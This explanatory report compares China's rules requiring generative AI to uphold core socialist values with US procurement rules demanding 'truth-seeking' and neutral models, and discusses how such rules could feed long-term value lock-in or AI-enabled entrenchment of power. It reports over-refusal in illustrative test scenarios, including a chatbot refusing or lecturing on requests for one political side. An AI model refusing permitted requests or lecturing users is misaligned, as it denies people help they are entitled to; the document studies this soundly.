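# State Requirements on the Political Values of AI, and Whose Values Could Become Permanent

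## What does it mean for a state to set an AI's values, and how could that last?

China requires generative AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values", the twelve values that the Chinese Communist Party named in 2012. The United States requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A large language model ("model" for short) is an AI system that learns to produce language from very large amounts of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Both governments have imposed an ideological requirement, meaning a binding state rule about what an AI system says or values on political or moral matters. Under both requirements a government judges a model's politics, even though American officials describe theirs as a ban on ideology and Chinese officials describe theirs as loyalty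 to a doctrine.

### Where a rule can act on a model

A developer trains a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a large amount of data, mostly from the web, and picks up language, facts and the attitudes common in that text. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves, for instance by having people write or grade sample answers and training the model towards the ones they prefer. The finished model runs inside a product, where the developer adds standing instructions and often software that checks inputs and outputs. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's guidance on the American rule, allows agencies to ask vendors about both stages of training, system-level prompts, content filters, changes that resellers make, and changes made to comply with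 a foreign government's regulations.

The earliest point at which a state can influence an AI's values is its training data. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) requires providers to reject any data source if more than 5 percent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that starts with violations of core socialist values. States also influence training data without regulating AI, through the media they control. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. It found long shared passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number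 of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of this text reached the dataset through other pages.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counts by website instead, and includes independent public broadcasters as well as outlets under state control. State media supplied 0.2 percent of Chinese-language pages and about the same share of English ones in 2025, but 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages. The two Chinese figures are more consistent than they seem, since 12 percent of 1.64 is about 0.2. The datasets and definitions differ, so this may be partly luck, but it suggests that a count of websites misses most of the state's text. Developers can also remove state text from their training data. The developers of one European model filtered out Russian state propaganda, arguing that Russian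 law had suppressed other views on some topics and left only the state-endorsed one on the web (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

Post-training gives finer control, because a developer can target particular questions. The Chinese standard suggests fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of examples) to make answers safer, as defined by the standard's own list of risks. Developers also get a growing share of their improvements from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment. American complaints also began with this stage. The presidential order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), objects to a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images, and attributes this to how its developer trained it.

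System instructions, or the system prompt, are text that the developer places before every conversation, for example on how to treat contested subjects. A developer can rewrite them in minutes without changing the model's parameters (the numbers set by training). An output filter also leaves the model unchanged, since it is separate software that blocks or replaces the model's answers. Under the Chinese standard, companies whose models run on a user's own device screen the answers against a keyword library. If such a company also releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, run and modify, the download includes everything the model learned in training but not the filter.

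A state can also control which AI products companies may sell or officials may buy, without changing the model itself. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how, in February and March 2026, President Trump and the Secretary of War designated Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The dispute was about limits on how the government could use the models, not anything they said about politics. The judge ruled for Anthropic in August, according to Huamani's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026). Anthropic challenged a parallel designation in a federal appeals court.

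### Three kinds of rule

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* apply to anyone who provides such services to the public in mainland China, and a company that refuses to comply loses access to that market. The measures exempt companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

The American rule is a condition of selling to the government. Agencies may buy only models that meet the two Unbiased AI Principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The same order says that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the ...", so a company that refuses loses federal contracts but keeps its other customers. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying the condition to its own contracting. The standards could still reach ordinary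 users if companies find it cheaper to offer everyone the same model than to make a separate one for the government, though the order does not require this.

Officials can also pressure a company without a formal rule, which American lawyers call jawboning. Calvert (2026), in *The JAWBONE Act*, contrasts it with formal censorship, which at least takes the form of public statutes that courts can promptly review. The line between pressure and ordinary politics is hard to draw because an official may criticise a business like anyone else. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, also points out that Americans have always considered much informal action of this sort constitutional.

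In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, used consumer-protection law to send AI companies what Kazaryan and Haek describe as formal demands, because chatbots had not put President Trump at the top of a ranking of presidents. Genevieve Lakier, the law professor who wrote the article on jawboning, said in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that an attorney general may enforce such laws but may not threaten to use them to change how a company's product ranks a president. Bailey never sued. FIRE, an American free-speech group, was sure that the threat put considerable pressure on the company to revise its chatbot's answers. That is a reasonable guess about the company, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's answers changed.

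The kinds also overlap. Lakier told The Spokesman-Review that withholding federal money over outputs the government calls biased "seems like an unconstitutional act of jawboning". If that is right, the purchasing rule is partly a way to pressure companies over what they sell to everyone else.

### Superintelligence and lock-in

A rule about today's chatbots matters more if AI becomes much more capable. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. American companies make the best models, and Chinese laboratories are some months behind. Nobody has released a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. But in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) see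 a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They also warn that whoever controls such a system could use it to seize power.

Lock-in means that some values or rulers have become so secure that they are very unlikely ever to be replaced. Writers define it differently, and their definitions can give different answers about the same case. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), applied the word to a civilisation whose key aspects are almost impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) objects that what is almost impossible depends on whose abilities count, and uses probability instead. It defines global value lock-in as the moment when the many values that powerful actors might have adopted shrink to a much smaller set, and it becomes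 very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values outside that set. If a government's AI could rewrite its own values at any time but would never choose to, change is clearly very unlikely, but whether it is "almost impossible" is arguable. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges a drawback of the probability test, which is that it puts a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions in the same class as a society that has settled its views after centuries of thought and remains open to argument.

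Lock-in may not require superintelligence. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes only artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

### From a rule to a permanent order

For a present-day ideological requirement to end in permanent political values, five things have to happen:

1. The rule changes models.
2. The change is deep enough to carry over to their successors.
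3. Someone builds a much stronger system while the rule holds.
4. The owner of that system gains a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to overpower or overrule all rivals.
5. The values then resist change.

None of these follows from the one before. A company can satisfy a censor with an output filter and leave the model itself unchanged. Even where training does change the model, developers may train its successor from scratch. Values could still carry over through material the developers reuse, such as filtered data, graded answers and test questions, or through web text that the state has already shaped. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove a particular training influence without damaging the model's quality. This is some reason to expect values to persist within a model, but weaker evidence that they would carry over to the next one.

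A state's rule may also have expired, or may not apply, when a superintelligence is developed. Vought's guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It encourages agencies to apply it to national security systems but does not require them to. The Chinese measures exempt work that never reaches the public. A superintelligence might well be developed first inside a laboratory or a defence ministry, where neither rule would apply to it. The rules could then affect it only through data and habits that its developers had carried over from their public products.

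Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, doubts that either country will gain a decisive lead, because Chinese laboratories follow American ones too closely for either country to stay far ahead. Drexel expects exported products and joint controls to do more than a technical lead to determine whose values AI carries. On the last step, *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant power with obedient AI could remove the usual causes of a regime's fall, including foreign invasion, the death of leaders and revolt. This argument is about whether that would be feasible, not whether anyone is likely to do it.

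Permanence by this route requires all five links to hold, so their probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, each link had an even chance and the links were independent, the total probability would be 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 percent. A chain of individually plausible steps can therefore be improbable as a whole. The result is very sensitive to the inputs, however, and at 80 percent per link it would be about 33 percent.

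The links are probably related, which can raise the total a good deal. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of each link *given that the earlier ones have held*. Very fast AI progress, for instance, would leave less time for a rule to lapse, could turn a lead of months into a decisive one, and could give the winner the means to entrench itself before anyone reacted. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of this, and the last three links each have a 90 percent chance if it happens and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Each of the three, judged alone, still has a 50 percent chance. But all three now hold together 36.5 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³) instead of 12.5 percent, and the chance of the whole chain is about 9 percent, three times the first answer. Dependence can also lower the total. If heavy political training made a country's models worse, success at the first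 link would reduce the chance of a decisive lead.

If any of these steps fails, this route to lock-in is closed, but others remain. *AGI and Lock-in* describes one that doesn't require a single winner, in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a lasting institution and arm it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, describes how it could happen without a state, through people and AI systems deferring to each other. In the paper's mathematical model, the threshold for lock-in is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1, where N is the number of agents and the two λs measure how much humans and AI trust one another. In simulations, the groups moved towards the truth when this product was 0.9, but every group converged on a falsehood when it was 1.1.

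## What does China require of generative AI?

Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, requires both providers and users of generative AI to uphold core socialist values. The twelve values are prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship for the individual. Several of these words would also suit a liberal constitution, so a developer can learn little from the list alone about what a chatbot may say. The Party decides how to interpret the values.

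The same article bans services from producing content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security and interests, harms the nation's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans "fake and harmful information" and content that advocates terrorism or extremism or promotes ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. Other clauses cover discrimination, intellectual property, personal rights, and the transparency and accuracy of the service. Phrases such as "the nation's image" and "social stability" have no obvious limit, and an official could apply either to ordinary criticism of a policy.

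The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the rules in April 2023. The draft required generated content to embody core socialist values, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023). The final text instead places the duty on the companies and people who provide and use the service.

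### Who must comply, and how filing works

The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, whether through a chat window or a programming interface. They don't cover internal research, and they appear not to cover a chatbot that a Chinese company offers only to customers abroad. They do cover a foreign chatbot that people in China can reach. If it breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

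Article 17 also requires some providers to file with the regulator. It applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", roughly those that could shape what many people think or help them to organise. These almost certainly include general chatbots. Providers must carry out a security assessment, file details of their algorithms, and amend the filing when the service changes. An application built on a model that another company has already filed goes through a simpler local registration. Article 17 sets no passing standard and does not expressly require companies to wait for approval, but in practice the filing works much like a licence because companies complete it before they open a chatbot to the public.

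The duties continue after launch. A provider is legally responsible, as the producer, for what its model generates. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop and remove the content, correct the fault, for example by further training, and report it to the authorities. Inspectors may ask where the training data came from and how workers labelled it. Penalties range from warnings and public criticism to suspension of the service, or prosecution if the conduct is a crime.

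### What counts as a violation

The national standard on basic safety requirements, GB/T 45654-2025, gives the security assessment measurable criteria. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks a recommended standard, which does not bind companies by itself. But its stated purpose is to support filing, registration and testing, so a company that wants its filing to succeed has good reason to follow it.

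Appendix A lists 31 safety risks in five groups, which correspond to the five clauses of Article 4. The group headed as violations of core socialist values has eight entries:

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests or harming the national image
- inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability
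- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- any other content that laws and regulations prohibit.

None of these entries mentions any of the twelve values. For testing purposes, a model upholds core socialist values if it avoids eight kinds of content, and it does not have to praise the Party. The standard comes closest to a positive duty where it requires companies to bring answers nearer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", but it sets no numerical target for this. The last entry allows a new law to add to the list without the standard being revised.

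Regulators elsewhere would recognise most of the other 23 risks. The 23 are nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, seven violations of people's rights such as defamation, and two kinds of poor answer (inaccurate or unreliable) in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

### From training data to refusals

A company starts with its data sources, which may be websites, suppliers or open datasets. It takes a sample from each source before collecting any data and another afterwards, and applies the standard's 5 percent limit on "illegal and unhealthy" content to both. That category covers all but two of the 31 risks, the exceptions being those about poor answers. The company may use foreign data, which here includes material from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard gives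 no ratio.

Because the limit applies to whole sources, a company can still use a large website with a few pages that attack the Party, but probably not a newspaper that attacks it every day. The company must then filter all the data it keeps, using keywords, classifiers (software that sorts text into categories) and human spot checks.

People who write or label training examples must take a course and pass an assessment, and they may not review their own work on the same task. A reviewer must approve every example meant to make the model safer. Under the standard, these examples should cover all 31 risks, but that check is optional, so a company can leave some risks out and still comply.

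The company then tests the model's answers, and at least 90 percent of a sample must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines model-generated content as what comes directly from the model, before any other processing. Read literally, this means a company cannot pass by adding an output filter to an unchanged model. A system prompt could still help, because the answer would come directly from the model. The definition is good evidence that the Chinese rules apply to the model as well as the product around it, although a tester with access only to the finished product would see filtered answers. Researchers have to measure separately how far the training changes a model's views.

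Finally, the model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. To test for excessive refusal, the company writes questions about China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, and about gender, age, occupation and health. A general chatbot therefore has to answer ordinary questions about the Chinese system rather than decline to discuss politics, which gives its developer a reason to train it to give acceptable answers. A specialised model need not answer questions on subjects outside its field, but those questions then go on the list it must refuse.

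### One model's route through the tests

Suppose that a company wants to launch a text chatbot in Chinese and English. It samples 1,000 pages from a discussion forum and finds 62 with illegal or unhealthy content. That is 6.2 percent, so it drops the forum. A news archive with 31 such pages in 1,000 stays. (The standard does not fix the size of this sample.)

The company also prepares its test materials. Appendix B calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords and three question banks: at least 2,000 questions for testing answers, at least 500 that the model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should answer. The sample sizes and pass marks below are the standard's minimums, and the results are invented.

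| Check | Sample | Pass mark | First result | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | at least 96% clean | 96.7% | not repeated |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | at least 98% clean | 98.3% | not repeated |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | at least 90% clean | 91.7% | 94.6% |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% clean | **88.4%** | 93.1% |
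| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused | **93%** | 97% |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused | 3% | **8%** |

The first version fails twice (in bold). The software flags too many of its answers, and the model responds to 21 of the 300 questions it should refuse. The company trains it on more examples of refusal. This fixes both faults but makes the model too cautious, and it refuses 24 harmless questions. The company then adds examples of good answers to questions about Chinese history and customs and trains it again. The third version refuses 96 percent of the forbidden questions and 4 percent of the harmless ones. Once the model passes the answer tests again, the company can file.

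The pass marks apply to a whole sample, so a model can fail every question on one risk and still pass. The answer bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the eight core-values risks. If 50 of its 2,000 questions concern separatism, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them, and a model that fails them all loses 2.5 percentage points. The refusal bank must contain at least 20 questions per risk. If 20 of its 500 questions concern one risk, a draw of 300 will contain about 12 of them, and a model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would score 96 percent and pass.

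A company would be unwise to rely on this, since one forbidden answer after launch could lead the regulator to intervene. The keyword library is a quicker tool for handling newly sensitive names and events. Appendix B says companies should update it at least once a week, while the question banks need updating only once a month.

The data checks also require only a 98 percent pass rate, so a training set of a billion documents could include 20 million that the software would flag. Models trained under the standard therefore probably still learn a good deal that the censors would rather exclude.

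### New rules and an approved corpus in 2026

Chinese authorities have issued about 20 regulations related to AI since June 2025, according to *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. It also reports that China had more than 700 million generative AI users in June 2026, 98 million more than six months earlier. Zheng Ning, a legal scholar quoted in the article, wants further rules that define more clearly what developers, operators and users are each responsible for.

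One of the new sets of rules covers companion chatbots. The CAC and four other central government departments released it in April, and it took effect on 15 July. It applies to services offered to the public that imitate a human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction, according to *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026). The rules for providers include content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction and stronger protections for minors and the elderly, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

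Most of this concerns users' welfare. But Xin, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues in *Embedded Values and Procedural Defence* (2026) that the draft of these rules differs in principle from laws on the same subject in New York and California. In Xin's view, American lawmakers treat AI as a value-neutral tool and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese regulators expect developers to build social values into the design. The comparison covers only companion chatbots, and the federal purchasing rule shows that American officials do not always treat AI as neutral.

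The state also supplies training data. On 15 September the Cyber Security Association of China released the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, a 120-gigabyte collection that developers can obtain after registering and verifying their identity. The association built it with the national internet emergency centre and companies including Baidu, iFlytek and Zhihu, under the guidance of the Party's central cyberspace office, according to ITHome's *Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0 Released* (2026). The association describes the data as high-quality and trustworthy. Cowhig, a translator, suggests in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (2026) that the selection may also filter out ideologically suspect material. This is a guess, but a plausible one given the standard's filtering rules.

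If the corpus were all plain Chinese text, at three bytes per character, it would hold about 40 billion characters. Developers now train large models on trillions of words or word fragments, so the corpus would make up well under 1 percent of the training data. It could influence a model more if developers used it repeatedly or late in training, or chose it because an officially backed source is unlikely to fail the 5 percent test.

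### The official reasons

Under Article 1, the Measures are meant to promote the healthy development and regulated use of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of individuals and organisations. Article 3 commits the state to giving development and security equal weight and to "tolerant and cautious" management. The exemption for work that never reaches the public fits this approach, because it lets laboratories experiment without having censors approve every model.

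Party publications are more direct about politics. The head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. In *Better Serving the Nation and Benefiting the People through Governance of the Online Ecosystem*, published in the Party journal *Qiushi*, Zhuang (2026) repeats Xi Jinping's warning that a party which fails the test of the internet will also fail the test of staying in power. He writes that regulators used to deal mainly with information and now also deal with data, algorithms, large models and agents. On this view, AI rules continue the agency's internet censorship for the same purpose.

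An accompanying *Qiushi* editorial, *Continuing to Foster a Clean and Upright Online Ecosystem* (2026), links online governance to "regime security". It blames online agitation for unrest in the Middle East and North Africa and for street riots in Western countries, and accuses hostile forces of using the internet to spread their ideology in China. *Clear Source, Clear Stream* (2026), published in the regulator's magazine *Zhongguo Wangxin*, lists covert mobilisation and targeted infiltration among the current risks. These concerns help explain why Article 17 singles out services with a capacity for social mobilisation.

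China's Ministry of State Security has warned that AI can threaten ideological security. Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, gives the example of networks that produce persuasive, human-sounding arguments so cheaply that someone could flood the country with them. Other governments worry about such networks too, but China's government also aims to protect the Communist Party's position as the ruling party.

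Officials also point to harms that have little to do with ideology. The *Qiushi* editorial mentions fraud, the publishing of private details, elderly people talked into bad purchases, children hooked on vulgar videos, and low-quality AI content. It reports that more than 95 percent of people are satisfied with the clean-up campaigns but doesn't name the survey. These harms are real enough that some of the rules would probably be popular even without the political ones.

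### Enforcement

From 2021 to 2025, the CAC removed 828 million items and took action against 170 million accounts across the whole Chinese internet, according to Cowhig's translation of Zhuang's article (2026). For AI, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and taken action against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps.

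The AI campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. The cases the CAC published involved swapped faces and voices, and AI characters with sexually explicit profiles or dialogue. "False information" can include political rumours, but the totals do not measure how often officials objected to a chatbot's political answers. According to Xinhua, the CAC also said that the services behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, four of the best-known Chinese chatbots, had tightened their review of training data and answers.

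CSET doubts that the standard's stricter requirements are enforceable, given the intense competition among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they replace their models. This is persuasive for the rules on personal information and copyright, CSET's examples of what the final version added. An outsider can hardly tell, for instance, whether a company had permission for every book in its training data. The doubt is less persuasive for political answers, because anyone with an account can find a forbidden answer, and Article 18 of the Measures gives users a right to report it. The hand checks on answers and refusals also take at least 1,600 questions, which is only a few days' work for a small team, so even a company that releases a new model every month could repeat them.

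A greater weakness may be that companies largely test themselves. They write their own question banks, which must contain a minimum number of questions for each risk, and they can choose easy questions. Companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax also helped draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Their involvement may explain why the pass marks are achievable, though a regulator that wanted the industry to grow might have chosen similar ones. Officials can compensate for easy question banks by asking their own questions, and the standard is also meant to guide regulators and outside testers.

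## What does the US government require of the models it buys?

The American rule began as two principles in Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Federal agencies enforce it through their contracts with AI vendors. The rule has no keyword libraries, question banks or pass marks.

### The two principles

The order tells agency heads to buy only large language models developed in accordance with both principles. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) refers to efforts to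 improve the representation and fair treatment of groups such as women and racial minorities. The second principle also forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs.

DEI is the only dogma the order names. The opening section, as printed in the Federal Register, calls DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI". It includes under DEI clear faults, such as distorting facts about race or sex or discriminating on those grounds, but also ideas such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists study and dispute these ideas, so a truthful model has to be able to discuss them.

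Besides the model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, the order describes one that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made such images for people of other races. Another asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The ban on partisan judgments applies equally to models that lean right, but all the examples lean left, so an official who reads the order will know that its drafters had left-leaning bias in mind.

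Developers may encode a judgment if the user prompts it or if it is "readily accessible" to the user. Under the first condition, a model may give a socialist or conservative critique of the budget to a user who asks for one. The second condition is broader, because the order requires the White House budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. On one reading, a company could sell agencies an openly partisan model as long as it published the instructions that made it so. The requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" counts against this reading, but the order doesn't settle the point.

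The word "intentionally" also narrows the rule. If a model picks up a political lean from web text without its developer intending it, the developer has not broken the ban on encoding judgments, though an agency could still decide that the model is not a neutral tool.

### What vendors must disclose

The budget office's guidance of December 2025, memorandum M-26-04, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It also turns the principles into a list of documents. At a minimum, an agency must ask each vendor for four things:

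- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product and what risks it found
- resources that help users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Most large developers already publish the first three, so meeting the minimum adds little work. An agency may ask for more if the planned use calls for it, and Vought suggests that chatbots serving the public might need this extra disclosure. The enhanced list includes system prompts, filters, the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and any training done outside the United States, with the country named. It also includes changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, such as California's or China's.

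Agencies should avoid demanding a model's parameters and other sensitive technical data. They do not have to apply the rule to models they get under a free open-source licence, though they should check those models against the principles before use. The rule does not cover AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork. For some products, only one principle matters much. Vought gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking is likely to be more relevant than neutrality.

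Under the memo's strongest provision, agencies should state in the contract that the disclosure requirements are material to eligibility and payment. This makes it easier to end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor that knowingly lies about a material requirement may also owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

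### How the contract wording changed

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, so its wording affects much of the federal market. It softened that wording considerably during 2026, though some changes along the way made it stricter. The March draft named DEI as a forbidden dogma and required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles. The June draft removed the reference to DEI but required vendors to "ensure" compliance, according to *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, by the American law firm Jenner & Block. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to that draft.

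The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), it drops most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Vendors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the models must acknowledge uncertainty. But the government can still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem.

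The change therefore makes a vendor that has made reasonable efforts fairly safe from an accusation of breach, but the vendor can still lose the business if officials dislike a test result. Vendors must also hand over documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists them.

The clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It overrides any conflicting terms of service and gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its purchasing regulations before formal rulemaking. GSA can therefore change or withdraw it fairly easily.

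The Pentagon followed on 20 October with three templates: a form for choosing how much a vendor must disclose, standard language for inviting bids, and standard contract language. Its buyers may adapt the wording to each purchase but must comply with the White House directives, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The department's AI strategy of January 2026 had already defined "responsible AI" as free from ideological "tuning" that interferes with a system's answers, and from any limits on use beyond those in statute, according to an article on LexBlog. The second condition matched a demand the department had been making of Anthropic since the previous autumn.

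### One contract, from bid to complaint

The Department of Energy's contract clause of April 2026 is stricter than GSA's final wording and gives more detail about what happens when something goes wrong. Suppose that a company offers the department a chatbot to answer the public's questions about energy. (The test results and prices below are invented.)

Before inviting bids, the office that wants the chatbot assesses its likely impact, including on civil rights, privacy and security. The winning company must then provide an acceptable use policy and guidance for users, and explain how it handles data, what the chatbot can do and where it tends to fail. The company must also give users a way to report bad answers. If the department asks, the company must describe its system prompts, the attacks it tried on the model before launch and how it watches for bias afterwards. If it built the chatbot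 on another developer's model, it must explain what it changed. It must give written notice before any material change likely to affect neutrality, whereas GSA's clause allows seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

Some months later, a user complains that the chatbot favours offshore wind power. The company runs a prompt-pair test, which compares answers to requests that differ only in their political direction. It writes 200 pairs, each with one request for the case in favour of a wind project and one for the case against. The chatbot writes the case in favour 198 times (99 percent) but the case against only 164 times (82 percent). It refuses or lectures the user in response to the other 36 requests for the case against.

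The department decides whether a gap of 17 percentage points breaks the contract. The clause refers to "material instances of systematic bias" but sets no threshold, whereas a Chinese company can compare its results with the pass marks in the national standard. If the department reasonably finds a material failure, it can send the company a written notice with a deadline. The company must then submit and carry out a plan to correct the failure at its own expense, perhaps by rewriting the system prompt or training the model further. If a second test gives 197 and 194, the department will probably take no further action.

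If the company misses the deadline, the Department of Energy may withhold payment for the affected work, suspend parts of the system or terminate the contract. It may also record the failure in the company's past-performance evaluation, which other agencies consult when they award contracts. A company with many federal customers could lose more money from a poor evaluation than from the withheld payment.

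The presidential order also requires contracts to make the vendor pay the cost of removing the model from the agency's systems if the agency terminates the contract for noncompliance. The department's clause does not mention this cost. GSA's clause would cap the vendor's charge at 25 percent of the value of the affected order, or $500,000 on an order worth $2 million.

The Energy clause also shows how the principles can conflict. It forbids default answers that "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Truth-seeking requires an accurate answer about the causes of climate change, but that answer disadvantages the view that humans play no part in it. The clause doesn't rank the two principles, so a vendor could face a complaint either way. The order creates less conflict because it forbids manipulating answers in favour of dogma, not every answer that disadvantages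 a viewpoint. The clause also omits the exception for judgments that a user can readily see, although the department's letter includes it in a definition.

### The case for the rule

Like any buyer, an agency may specify what it is buying, so its contract can require a chatbot to be accurate and nonpartisan just as it can require one to speak Spanish. The case for requiring neutrality is strongest for tools that serve the public. Someone who dislikes the politics of a commercial chatbot can use another, but someone with a question about a federal benefit may have only the agency's. Taxpayers of every party also pay for it. Few people would want a government chatbot to favour the party in power, and a neutrality rule that officials applied evenly would also forbid that.

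Even some critics of the wording agree that the government should evaluate models for bias. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that objected to the earlier drafts, said so in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The disclosure requirements are useful whatever one thinks of the principles, because an agency should know what instructions its chatbot follows.

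### The case against it

McSherry objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" because it could mean very different things to different people. She worries that the government could use it to label particular content ideological and refuse to work with companies whose models produce it. The worry is reasonable because the clause doesn't define the phrase, and the government runs the tests. An official could treat a model's account of systemic racism as ideology and its account of free markets as economics, or the reverse.

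Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the principles with "Hallelujah". She told Will that the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Part of the technical problem is that a model's answers vary with small changes in wording, and people disagree about what a neutral answer to many political questions would be. The contractual problem is that many agencies buy through resellers who cannot retrain the model, as Vought acknowledges in his guidance. These objections are strong against the June draft, which required vendors to "ensure" compliance, but weaker against a duty to make reasonable efforts, because a vendor that cannot guarantee neutrality can still run the kind of paired test described above and reduce the gap.

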